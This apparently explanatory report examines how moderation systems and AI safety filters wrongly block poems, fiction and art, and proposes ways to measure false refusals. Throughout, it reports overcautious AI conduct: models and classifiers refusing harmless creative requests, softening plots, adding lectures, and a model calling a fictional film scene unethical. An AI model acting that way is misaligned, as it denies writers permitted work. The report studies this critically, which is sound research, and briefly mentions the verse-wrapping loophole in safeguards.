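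AI models can also use context, which keyword filters could not. A filter that blocks the word "dick" also blocks *Moby Dick*, but any current chat model can recognize the novel's title. The most absurd filter mistakes are therefore a poor guide to what a hardened model would refuse. They are a better guide to what the simpler classifiers around a model might block, although some models also still react to single alarming words.

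A filter can only allow or block a page, but a model can write a poisoning scene and leave out the recipe. This could give models a much better trade-off between safety and false refusals than the one Kaiser measured for filters.

AI developers would find it harder to copy the way libraries unblock material. A library can turn off the filter for an adult because most of what it blocks is legal for adults to see, but working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. A developer could still review complaints about harmless requests that were blocked. But when a filter company removes *Moby Dick* from its list, it fixes that mistake for every customer. Each new poem is different, so approving one after an appeal helps the next poet only if the developer also uses it to improve the safeguard.

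## What did automated moderation do to art and writing on platforms?

A social media platform that wrongly removes a poem hides it from everyone on the site, while a school filter blocks it only for the school's users. The poem's author may also lose the account. Most of the evidence comes from disputed cases, so it shows how these mistakes happen better than how often they happen. Software was not always to blame, since human reviewers also misread poems and one famous photograph did break the platform's rule.

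### The photograph that broke the rule

In September 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted "The Terror of War" on Facebook, in a list of seven photographs that changed the history of warfare. Nick Ut's 1972 photograph, which won a Pulitzer Prize, shows nine-year-old Kim Phuc running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook suspended Egeland's account. CBLDF's *Facebook Blocks Then Restores Famous Vietnam War Photo Due to Nudity* (2016) describes how the newspaper *Aftenposten* used the photograph in its coverage of the suspension and received its own moderation notice. Facebook also deleted a post by Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, according to The Irish Times' *Aboutface*.

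After a public outcry, Facebook restored the photograph to all the posts it had removed it from. The company said the photograph's historical importance outweighed the value of "protecting the community by removal" (Fortune, 2016). Cremer reported in *Norway uproar gets Facebook to stop censoring iconic photo* (2016) that Facebook also said a picture of a naked child would normally break its rules and might count as child pornography in some countries.

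The photograph does show a naked child, so a perfect nudity detector would have flagged it too. Anthropic's biology filter had a similar problem until the company rewrote its rules. But Facebook's statement made an exception for only one famous image. An unknown photographer with a similar picture from another war would still have broken the rule, and a prime minister probably would not have complained on their behalf. A general exception would also be risky, because moderators would have to decide which pictures of naked children are historically important, and a wrong decision could leave an image of abuse online.

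### Poems removed as hate speech

Meta's moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram can go to the Oversight Board, a body designed to rule on them independently. Several of the Board's cases concern poems.

In 2022 a Facebook user wrote that the Russian army in Ukraine had become fascist, and ended the post with lines from "Kill him!" by the Soviet poet Konstantin Simonov, which urge the reader to kill "the fascist". About 20,000 people saw it. According to the Oversight Board, a human reviewer removed the post as hate speech, and a second reviewer agreed when the user appealed a few hours later. Meta reversed the decision only after the Board chose the case. Neither reviewer's decision involved an automated filter, so adding human review to automated moderation would not necessarily have kept the post up.

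Reviewers may also see too little of a work. An Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem as a carousel, a series of images that readers swipe through. According to Meta's *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025), the poem criticised the government's treatment of marginalised groups and called for people to protest, and its second image contained slurs for LGBTQ+ people. Moderators assessed only that image, and Meta removed part of the poem. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* found that they had missed vital context and recommended letting reviewers see the whole carousel before deciding. A safety classifier that reads a model's answer without the user's question can make a similar mistake.

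Meta also removed a Korean poem, Lee Dong Soon's "The Scream of General Hong Beom-Do", under its hate speech policy. It restored the poem once the Oversight Board asked about it, according to the Board's *Political Korean poem* (2024).

Meta's policy allows people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way if their intent is clear, which should protect much of this work. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta removed anyway. One showed a rap battle in which a white rapper repeated a Black rapper's earlier lines, replacing the N-word with a slur for white people. Another was a podcast clip in which a drag queen described herself with a Greek slur for gay men. A third told the story of a 19th-century Indian revolutionary from the Dalit community, using a caste name that Dalits have reclaimed. Only one of the five was in English. Meta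 admitted that all five removals were wrong.

The Board had criticised similar mistakes in several earlier cases, including a drag performance and a post about queer narratives in Arabic history. An exception in the written rules therefore did not reliably protect the people it was meant for.

### One mistake, hundreds of removals

Automation can repeat a single bad decision many times. Meta's Media Matching Service banks are collections of images and videos that reviewers have judged to break its rules. Software looks for copies and can remove them without a person reviewing the new post.

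In September 2020 a Colombian user posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of the country's national police, with three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in a bank that its software used to identify posts for removal. Somebody had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake, so the software was also removing it from other people's posts. According to the Oversight Board, 210 of the 215 users who appealed won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

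The Oversight Board was particularly concerned that Meta did not measure how accurate its banks were for each policy. A bank covering violence could cause political cartoons to be removed by mistake, even as a bank of terrorist propaganda worked well, without Meta knowing. Meta later said it was testing a tool that would use appeals to find the causes of mistaken removals, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

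A drill music case shows how much an artist can lose. Drill is a kind of rap whose performers often describe street violence in the first person, mixing fact with boasting and invention. In January 2022, London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review posts containing "Secrets Not Safe", a new track by the rapper Chinx (OS), because the police feared gang retaliation. Meta's specialists decided that the lyrics referred to a 2017 shooting and amounted to a veiled threat.

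The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) describes how Meta removed a 21-second clip posted by a small music account, then 52 more posts containing the track. Meta also added the clip to a matching bank, which led to another 112 automatic removals. One of the 52 posts was on Chinx (OS)'s own account. The penalty for that post put him over Meta's limit, so the company disabled his account, and an automated process permanently deleted it six months later. The Board later found too little evidence of a credible threat and overturned the original removal, but by then nobody could restore the artist's account.

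Before the Board took the case, an ordinary reviewer without the police's information had restored the clip on appeal. Eight days later, after a second police request, Meta's specialists removed it again. The police information may have made the lyrics seem more dangerous than they were, but a reviewer without it could miss a real threat. The Board accepted that the police had an "understandable anxiety" about gun and knife violence, according to City AM's *Meta's independent board overturns police requested music video ban*.

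The police told the Board, in corrected figures, that they had made 992 requests to social media and streaming companies about music between June 2021 and May 2022, all of them about drill. The companies removed material in 879 cases, or 89%. Drill is especially popular with young Black people in Britain, so the police's choice of what to report made moderation fall heavily on one group's music before any software compared clips.

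### A filter on stories people were still writing

The closest case to a hardened AI model is *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game from the Utah company Latitude. A player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. In 2021 the game ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 and attracted more than 20,000 players a day.

That April, OpenAI found that some players were getting the game to generate sexual stories about children and told Latitude to act, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Latitude agreed with banning such stories, but says in *OpenAI and Filters* that it had to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would have ruled out the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. It feared that OpenAI would shut it down if it did neither. Latitude built its own filter and began testing it without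 telling the players.

The filter made some ridiculous mistakes. Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop". One player told Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* that the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle right after a swear word appeared in it. When the same player wrote as a mother, the game blocked the character from hugging her children goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of material that the filter should have caught but missed.

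The rule against sexual content involving children was hard to apply because it covered a combination of two things that are each acceptable alone. Children appear in all kinds of stories, and sexual content about adults was allowed and common. A player who analysed 188,000 adventures exposed by a security flaw found sexually explicit words in 31% of them. To apply the rule, a filter has to detect whether an age and a sexual phrase describe the same character. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* says that Latitude began with a blocklist, which can't do that.

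An earlier filter in the game, an optional "safe mode", removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. Some players thought it improved the erotic writing, because the model switched to analogies and euphemisms. A word filter can therefore push forbidden material into figurative language instead of removing it.

The first version of Latitude's filter also banned players automatically, and some of those bans were wrong. The model sometimes generated the forbidden material itself, so some players lost their accounts over passages they had not written. Players found unsafe text in the stories that Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude later concluded that OpenAI's original model was trained on unsafe text as well.

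In August 2021 Latitude and OpenAI agreed that when a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, the story would continue on Latitude's own, slower models instead of being blocked. Latitude also stopped having staff read private stories, a practice that had angered players as much as the false flags.

Latitude has since changed its main AI supplier and relaxed its moderation much further. Its *How does content moderation work?* says that it no longer moderates unpublished single-player stories, although the AI still has limits meant to stop it from producing content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children. The game generates several possible continuations, so if one fails the filter, another can replace it. If the filter still stops a story, a player who thinks it was wrong can press a button to continue, according to Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?*. Latitude says players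 now rarely have trouble with the filters, but it doesn't give a false-flag rate or say how much forbidden material still gets through.

### Whose language the systems misread

Novelists, comedians and rappers use slurs for many reasons, and some communities have reclaimed slurs used against them. In their audit of moderation tools, Proebsting and colleagues found that the tools flagged harmless text about some groups far more often than average. Two studies from 2026 looked at reclaimed slurs in social media posts.

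Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 100 posts for each of three slurs, one historically aimed at Black people, one at LGBTQ+ people and one at women. They asked 21 members of those communities whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed way and whether they would report it as hate speech. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the slur against gay men and only 0.06 for the N-word.

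These annotators came from professional networks for people in AI, and 21 people can't represent three communities. But their disagreement matters because platforms often assume they can settle what counts as hateful by asking members of the group concerned. A short post often leaves out who wrote it and for whom. A novel usually supplies that context, though a single line of dialogue sent to an AI model may not.

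The researchers also compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting abusive comments, and found a poor match. For two of the three slurs, the tool's scores were closer to the answers annotators gave when they imagined that the writer came from outside the community. In effect, the tool was more likely to score a Black writer's use of the N-word as if an outsider had written it.

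Perspective API is closing, and platforms are turning to language models. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used the same 300 posts to test eight possible replacements, four built for moderation and four general-purpose. They compared each system's labels with the annotators' majority vote using Cohen's kappa, another scale on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been about 59% accurate. Only two systems were more accurate than that, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

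WildGuard, a safety classifier built to check conversations with chat models, flagged all of the reclaimed posts as harmful and nearly all of the hateful ones, so it hardly distinguished between the two. The posts were not requests to a chat model, so this is not a fair test of how well WildGuard does its usual job. But the result suggests what could happen if a novelist pasted dialogue containing the same words into a chat.

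Every system did worst on the N-word. Only Meta's Llama 3 agreed with the annotators more often than chance would predict, and its agreement score was just 0.04. More of the mistakes would therefore affect Black writers.

Adding an explanation to the instructions helped some systems and made others worse. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, it recognised more reclaimed posts, but its scores for hateful posts also fell, which increases the risk of missing real abuse. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, were well behind the best available when the study appeared. Newer models may do better, though the test would still include posts on which the annotators disagreed.

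### Writers who hold back or leave

People who see others lose posts may change what they write. In early 2020, as staff went home during the pandemic, Twitter moved much of its moderation to AI. Ramnath Chellappa and Jonathan Gomez Martinez of Emory University analysed 3.8 million tweets and replies posted from January to May that year by 2,751 users, of whom 1,224 identified themselves as LGBTQ+ in their profiles. Goizueta Business School's *Is AI Censoring Us?* reports that these users used 27% less reclaimed language when the AI moderation was in effect.

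The researchers believe that users toned down their language to suit the software. Some probably did, but the pandemic also changed what people talked about in the same months. If the historical data left out posts that Twitter had removed, part of the fall would reflect those removals rather than self-censorship. A matching figure for the other 1,527 users would help separate these effects, but the school's article does not give one. The study is still the best evidence here that stricter moderation changes how people write, because it covers thousands of users and did not rely on finding people with complaints.

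Evidence about lost income is weaker. LGBTQ+ creators on YouTube reported losing advertising money on videos that contained words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a group of them sued, as Balestri recounts in *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (2024). These allegations don't establish how much money anyone lost or why.

Anecdotes suggest that some people left *AI Dungeon* after the filter arrived. The game's rating in Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. Over a few days, the chat server of a new rival, NovelAI, went from no members to more than 6,000. But some players deliberately lowered the rating, and they were angry about privacy as well as false flags. Joining a chat server is also easier than moving to a new product, and NovelAI had not yet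 released one.

One player was using the game to work through childhood sexual abuse, because it let them pause or rewrite a scene at any time. The filter and staff reviews were meant to stop stories that sexualised children, but they also made the game feel unsafe to that player.

### When platforms remove too little

Weak moderation also harms people. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an Instagram account that posted a sexualised AI image based on a photograph of an Indian woman who was a public figure. A user reported it as pornography, but Meta's system automatically closed the report after 48 hours without review, then closed the user's appeal in the same way. Meta removed the image and disabled the account only after the Oversight Board took the case. It then added the image to a matching bank, which could protect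 the woman from further copies using the same technology that had spread the mistake about the Colombian cartoon.

Platforms handle too many posts for people to consider each one carefully. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) explain in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* that a large platform therefore needs one set of categories that software and moderators can apply to everyone. The categories make decisions faster and more consistent, but they let through some posts that hurt people and remove others that don't.

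A stricter rule for everyone would not prevent all of this harm. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh interviewed 12 people with phobias, trauma or other sensitivities. One had recently miscarried and found a friend's pregnancy announcement devastating. Another, recovering from binge eating, struggled with photographs of restaurant meals. No sensible platform would ban either kind of post. The researchers built a browser extension that blurs or alters the upsetting part of a post for one user and leaves it unchanged for everyone else. The extension might suit a reader who wants to avoid violent poems, but it would do nothing about a threat against someone else or working instructions for a weapon.

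### What appeals reveal about mistakes

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how many complaints they receive about their decisions and how many decisions they reverse. But the share of appeals that succeed can be far above or far below the share of removals that were wrong, because few people appeal and those who do are not typical.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake. Its reviewers recognise 80% of the mistakes that reach them and never restore a post that broke the rules. The table shows two hypothetical sets of appeals.

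| | Mostly wronged users appeal | Mostly other users appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against mistaken removals | 300 | 50 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 100 | 950 |
| Posts restored | 240 | 40 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 60% | 4% |
| Share of all removals reversed | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of removals that were mistakes | 10% | 10% |

An artist who depends on an account has a strong reason to appeal, while someone who posted a joke may not bother. A spammer might appeal every removal automatically. Even the 10% in the last row is a percentage of removed posts, not of all harmless posts.

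In the Colombian cartoon case, unusually, the reversal rate was close to the true error rate. Every removal concerned the same image, and Meta eventually reversed them all, so all 215 users who appealed were right. Reviewers still rejected five of those appeals. In the Simonov case, a reviewer rejected the appeal, so the statistics would have counted the original mistake as a correct decision.

Some mistakes never enter the figures because users normally can't appeal decisions made by Meta's internal specialists. Those specialists decided the drill track case, and the user who posted the clip could appeal only because Meta's staff made an error.

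The Oversight Board's results are even less representative. In its first five decisions, it overturned four removals and upheld one, as Montero Regules noted in *The Facebook Oversight Board and 'Context'* (2021). The Board picks a handful of difficult or important cases, so this doesn't mean that 80% of Facebook's removals were wrong. Its summary decisions, which include the Korean poem and the five posts from 2026, cover only cases in which Meta has already admitted a mistake, so their reversal rate is 100% by design.

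Meta audits the accuracy of its reviewers and software, and these audits should be a much better guide than appeals. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to publish the results for hate speech in a form that allows comparison between languages or regions. Meta has since launched a new system for measuring accuracy and promised to share data as it matures, but in June 2026 the Board was still waiting for the figures.

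## How can the cost be measured?

Appeals are a poor guide to a filter's error rate, but a developer can measure it directly by testing the system on requests known to be harmless.

### A test that isolates style

To measure how much hardening hinders writers, a developer needs four sets of requests, made up of harmless prose, harmless verse or fiction, harmful prose, and harmful verse or fiction. Each prose request has a counterpart in verse or fiction that asks for the same thing. For example, a teacher's question about what gives fireworks their colours would appear once as a plain question and once as a rhyme. The developer runs all four sets through the old system and the hardened one, then counts the refusals, blocks and fallbacks.

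The prose sets are needed because hardening can make a system refuse more requests of every kind, and a rise that affects prose equally isn't a penalty for writing in verse. The harmful sets show how much protection the extra refusals added. Without them, a developer could get a perfect score by switching off every safeguard. Standard collections of harmful requests already exist, so researchers don't have to write new ones.

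The style gap, G, is the false-refusal rate F for verse or fiction minus the rate for the matching prose:

G = F(verse or fiction) − F(prose)

The cost of hardening that is specific to style is the change in that gap:

Change in G = G(after) − G(before)

Here is a hypothetical result:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prose refused | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 points |
| Harmless verse refused | 1% | 6% | 5 points |
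| Style gap | 0.5 points | 5 points | 4.5 points |

Refusals of harmless verse rose by 5 points, but refusals of harmless prose also rose by half a point, so only 4.5 points of the increase are specific to verse. Someone who tested only the hardened system would find a 5-point gap between verse and prose and attribute all of it to hardening, even though half a point of the gap existed before. The benefit can be calculated the same way. If the catch rate rises from 60% to 90% for harmful verse and from 96% to 97% for harmful prose, 29 of the 30 points gained for verse are specific to verse.

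Comparing paired requests only works if they differ in style and nothing else. A verse version is often longer, and a poet may write "blood" where the plain question had "red". If the system refuses the poem, that word could be the cause. The developer can keep alarming words the same in both versions, or record such features and estimate their effects separately. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) estimated separate effects for a prompt's wording, the persona given to the model and the choice of model. One of its methods was logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of a refusal when the others stay fixed.

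Many poets probably also write plain prose requests for poems or paste in drafts for comments, so the test should cover more than requests in verse. It should include pairs such as a plain request for an elegy and one for an essay about the same death, or the same question about a pasted poem and a pasted article.

It is best to run the old and new systems at the same time. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a study of attacks and defences, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) estimated that results could drift by up to 10 points between rounds of testing, enough to hide a 4.5-point change.

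### How many poems the test needs

A system that refuses none of 300 harmless poems could still have a false-refusal rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of it answering all 300 is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. When there are no refusals, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of poems, so ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 poems.

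Measuring a change can take more requests. With 300 in each harmless set, the 4.5-point change in the example would have a margin of error of about 3.2 points either way. With 1,000, the margin would be about 1.8 points, and a margin of half a point would take roughly 12,500. These margins apply if all the results are independent. Sending the same poems to both systems usually makes the margins smaller.

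Sending 300 different poems shows more about how the system treats poems in general than sending 30 poems ten times each, because the repeats show only whether it treats a given poem consistently.

### Choosing and labelling the requests

Working writers are the best source of harmless requests for the test. A developer could have a language model write thousands of harmless poems in an afternoon, but they would probably resemble each other, and many would be tamer than what writers actually send. A novelist might paste in forty pages that include a murder and ask only whether the dialogue sounds natural. Writers would also need to contribute requests that an AI model answered, because a test built only from refused requests would be as lopsided as the Reddit complaints.

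Published literature includes many violent or disturbing texts that are plainly legitimate, such as murder ballads and war poems. A developer can test a model by asking it to translate, summarise or imitate them. But the model may recognise a famous poem and treat it more leniently than an unknown poet's work, so the test also needs unpublished writing.

Who counts as a writer also matters. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of how refusals might help creative writers, accepted anyone who identified as one, at any level of expertise. It began with sessions with eight people who had all used language models for creative writing. Recruiting this way is sensible for gathering ideas about design, but a test of the cost that did the same could miss people who gave up on AI because it kept refusing, and it couldn't show whether professionals have more trouble than hobbyists.

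Some requests will be hard to label and will need two kinds of reader, such as a novelist to judge whether a scene needs a technical detail and a chemist to judge whether the detail would help a poisoner. Even for short prompts, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, got worse labels from human workers than from a panel of language models, which they attributed to the workers' lack of expertise.

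When the readers still disagree about some requests, the developer can report the false-refusal rate with and without them. Suppose the readers disagree about 15 of 300 poems, and the system refuses 9 of those and 6 of the other 285. The false-refusal rate is 2.1% without the disputed poems and 5% if they all count as harmless.

### What XSTest and OR-Bench leave out

The two best-known tests of false refusals contain very little literature. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) designed *XSTest* to find models that react to alarming words. They wrote 25 harmless prompts for each of ten types by hand, plus 200 harmful prompts that differ from the harmless ones as little as possible. Every prompt is a one-sentence question in English, which leaves no room for a poem, a scene or a chapter.

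Fiction appears mainly in one of the ten prompt types, requests for private details about invented characters, such as James Bond's social security number. A few other prompts involve games or films. One asks for the best way to blow up a fake hospital in a film, and a Mistral model with a cautious system prompt replied that doing so would be unethical.

GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 harmless prompts (6.4%), including 13 of the 25 about fictional characters (52%). With only 25 prompts per type, one refusal moves the rate for that type by 4 points, and a model that refuses none of them could still have a true refusal rate of 11%.

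By 2024 XSTest had become too easy for the best models, so Cui and colleagues built a much larger test with 80,000 harmless prompts. They gave a language model harmful requests and had it rewrite them as harmless ones that other models might still refuse. At first the model often moved the request into a story, such as by asking how to steal a car in a movie. To get more variety, the researchers told it not to frame prompts as fiction. The method could still produce a request about making a realistic prop knife for a play, but the instructions steered the test away from the fictional prompts that a study of style needs.

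The harder version of OR-Bench has about 1,000 prompts, chosen because several leading models had refused them. Scores on it help compare models, but they don't measure how often a model refuses ordinary users. The labels are also imperfect. Three language models voted on whether each prompt was harmless, and Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the candidate prompts were harmful, about 1.8% of the accepted ones would be too. A model that correctly refused only those prompts would still appear to have a false-refusal rate of 1.8%.

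Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. The 2026 comparison of 21 models on the same benchmark found almost no relationship. The correlation seems to depend heavily on which models researchers compare, which is another reason to test one system before and after a change.

### One filter, several error rates

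Papers on safety classifiers often give a single low figure for false positives. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports 4.80% on XSTest for its classifier, Arbiter. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee et al., 2026) found that Meta's Llama Guard rejected 1.83% of the harmless prompts in two sets combined. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) gives an average below 1.5% for HERALD, which reads a model's internal activations.

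These figures can't rank the three classifiers, because each comes from different material. The rate for a single classifier also varies a lot between test sets:

| Classifier | Harmless material | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HERALD | Coding and school mathematics problems | 0% |
| HERALD | General instructions (Alpaca) | 2.9% to 6.1% |
| Llama Guard | General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 1.37% |
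| Llama Guard | OR-Bench | 2.20% |
| Arbiter | XSTest | 4.80% |
| Arbiter | Real messages to a chatbot (ToxicChat) | 5.19% |
| Arbiter | A general safety test (Aegis 2.0) | 38.45% |

Most of the seven sets behind HERALD's average flag rate consist of factual or technical tasks. In tests with one of four models, HERALD flagged 6.1% of Alpaca's open-ended instructions and an average of 0.6% across the other six sets. Adding more mathematics problems would lower the average further without changing how often HERALD flags writers' requests.

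Arbiter's 38% may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as harmless. The rate also depends on the training data. A version trained on ToxicChat flagged only 12.6% of the same harmless prompts but missed 26% of the harmful ones, compared with 8% for the version in the table.

Small differences between rates may not be meaningful. Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 prompts in one set and 22 of 1,000 in the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Arbiter's 4.80% on XSTest is 12 of 250 prompts, so three more mistakes would have raised it to 6%.

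Other results suggest that a low average rate of false flags could hide a much higher rate for creative work. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested six classifiers on 428 harmless pairs of images and text, some of them involving fictional scenarios or public-domain works. The pairs were deliberately difficult, because the image or the text could look dangerous on its own. The best classifier flagged 42.52% of them, and another flagged 78.27%. In *SelfGrader* (2026), one combination of safeguards flagged 47% of harmless prompts on average but 96% of a set of programming problems. Safeguards that wrongly flag so much code might also wrongly flag verse.

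Some papers don't give a false-positive rate for each test. *GLiGuard* reports its benchmark results as F1 scores, which combine missed harmful items and wrongly flagged harmless ones in one number. On a test with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, a classifier that misses 36 harmful prompts and flags no harmless ones has an F1 of 0.90 for the harmful class and a false-positive rate of 0%. A classifier that catches every harmful prompt but wrongly flags 44 harmless ones has the same F1 and a false-positive rate of nearly 18%.

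### Worse answers that may not count as refusals

Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a man kills his sister's fiancé, and the model writes one in which the two men talk it through. Under Röttger and colleagues' rules, this is a full refusal because the answer offers only an alternative. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale from a direct answer to a moralising shutdown, on which the scene would probably score 2, a soft or partial refusal. Under the rules for the automated judge in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), it isn't a refusal, because the reply doesn't explicitly decline the request.

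*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a good scheme for this purpose. It scores what the model delivered instead of what it said it would do, classifying each answer as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance. For non-compliant answers, it also records the stated reason, any moral criticism and any substitute the model supplied. Two people who applied the scheme to 100 answers agreed every time on how far the model had complied.

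An automated judge matched the human labels on compliance 95% of the time. It was less reliable on subtler features, agreeing 83% of the time on whether the model had supplied a substitute and 81% on whether it had steered the user towards a supposedly better request. All the requests in the study were harmful, so a lecture may sometimes have been appropriate, but the same lecture is a burden on a writer who asks for a harmless poem.

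A developer could measure the four main kinds of worse answer as follows:

| Problem | What to record |
|---|---|
| Softened plot | Which elements are missing from a list the writer made in advance |
| Added lecture | Whether there is one, and whether the writer can simply delete it |
| Silent downgrade | Whether writers prefer the old system's answers when they don't know which is which |
| Request for justification | How many extra messages the writer has to send, and whether the work then arrives |

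In a blind comparison, writers see two answers to the same request in random order, one from each system. Nobody tells them which is which, or that the study is about safeguards. They choose the one they would rather work from, or call it a tie. Researchers should count explicit refusals separately, because a refusal would reveal which system is which.

If writers prefer the old system in 120 of 200 choices, its share is 60%, with a margin of about 7 points either way. The margin would be wider if only a few writers made all the choices. An update may also change more than the safeguards, so the preference could have another cause. To check, the writers should also compare answers to tame requests, such as a sonnet about daffodils. If they prefer the old system by as much on those, the new system's writing may simply be worse overall.

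Automatic scoring can distort any of these measures. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) cites work by Eiras and colleagues in which a change of style alone made Llama Guard flag harmless text more often. A developer that scored answers with such a classifier could mistake harmless verse for a successful attack and underestimate its catch rate. Automatic judges can also refuse to score answers, as Koenitz and colleagues found when rating game puzzles. In the study by Li and colleagues, the judge refused to classify 0.5% of the answers, which is as large as the false-refusal rate for prose in the example above. People should check a sample from each of the four sets, including answers the automatic judge refused to score.

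### Finding the cause of a refusal

A total count of refusals doesn't show how many came from the model and how many from a filter. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the filter replaced each answer it blocked with a fixed message, so they could count its blocks exactly and then count the model's own refusals. The filter accounted for 0%, 41% to 45%, or 99% of all refusals, depending on what it could read.

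Counting each safeguard's refusals separately can still mislead a developer about what to fix, because two safeguards may reject the same poems. Suppose a filter blocks 40 of 1,000 harmless poems and the model refuses 20 of the rest, for a false-refusal rate of 6%. With the filter off, the model might refuse 35, including 15 that the filter had blocked. Removing the filter would then let through 25 more poems instead of 40, and the rate would fall only to 3.5%. The developer can measure this overlap by testing the system with each safeguard switched off in turn.

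Outside researchers usually can't tell which words or training examples led a model to refuse, and the model's own explanation is weak evidence. In the study by Li and colleagues, 23% of refusals included no reason and 70% appealed to ethics, but neither kind of answer identifies the cause.

Researchers can look for the cause of a refusal by changing one feature of the request at a time, for example by turning a poem into prose or replacing an alarming word. But some refusals have no single cause. A system might answer a poem about a storm and a plain question containing the word "bomb", yet refuse a poem containing "bomb". That refusal depends on the combination of verse and word, and there is no obvious way to determine how much each contributed.

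### Measuring in live use

A fixed test can't fully represent what people send, so a developer also needs figures from live use. The safest way to start is to run the new filter without enforcing it. The old filter stays in force while the developer records what the new one would have flagged. The untried filter doesn't block anyone's poem this way, but the developer can't learn from these records how users would have reacted or how attackers would have adapted.

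Reviewers then read a random sample of the flagged requests. If the filter flags 10,000 of a million requests, and reviewers judge 300 of a sample of 400 to be harmless, about 7,500 of the flags are mistakes. If nearly all the unflagged requests are harmless, which reviewers can check with a second sample, the false-refusal rate is about 0.75%.

The rate for verse could be much higher. If the million requests included 10,000 harmless poems and the filter flagged 600 of them, the rate would be 6%. Only about 24 of the 600 would appear in the sample of 400, too few for a precise estimate. The developer should therefore review a larger share of flagged verse and fiction than of other flagged requests, and correct for this when calculating the overall rate.

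Once the filter is in use, appeals will reveal some of its mistakes, with the same biases as appeals on social media. The developer can also count how often people reword a flagged request, how many attempts they need and how often they leave. These counts are inconclusive, since attackers also reword requests and people leave conversations for many reasons. Turning the filter on for a random tenth of users would help by letting the developer compare how often people with and without the filter retry or leave.

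These figures can go out of date when people start sending different kinds of requests, for example during a national poetry competition. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a system for detecting such changes. The system detected the change in 694 of 800 trials, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 10% depending on the classifier. An alarm means only that the requests look different, so the developer would still have to check whether the filter was making more mistakes.

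Privacy limits how well the cost can be measured. Reviewers have to read a flagged request to judge it, as staff did with players' stories in *AI Dungeon*, and the request may contain an unpublished novel or a poem about the writer's own abuse. Removing names doesn't help much if the text itself identifies the author. A developer could review only the work of people who consent, but those who refuse may be the ones writing about the most sensitive subjects, which filters are also more likely to flag.

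Developers of some services may have no readable records to review. In the design that Min and colleagues tested, the request, the answer and the filter's decision all stay encrypted, so the company running the service could not count its refusals. It would have to rely on test sets and voluntary reports from users.

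## Can the loophole be closed without refusing harmless work?

A developer can probably close much of the loophole without refusing many more harmless poems, because a safeguard can check what an answer contains instead of how the user asked for it. But every remedy has some drawback, and the published tests mostly concern weapons, politics or crime, so their results may not apply to poetry.

### Training on harmless verse too

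The obvious fix for unbalanced training data is to add harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. Bosco and Srinivasan stopped most of their detectors from flagging harmless wrapped requests this way. López-Ávila and colleagues tried something similar on a chat model's own refusals.

For each harmful political request in the training set, a generator wrote a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same topic. For instance, it might pair a demand for election propaganda with a factual question about the same election. Training taught the model to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. It also penalised the model when its answers to harmless requests departed from those it would have given before safety training. This penalty might also stop those answers from becoming blander.

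The researchers then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs:

| | Without paired training data | With paired training data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 32.94% (507) | 4.16% (64) |
| Harmful requests refused | 91.88% (1,414) | 87.72% (1,350) |

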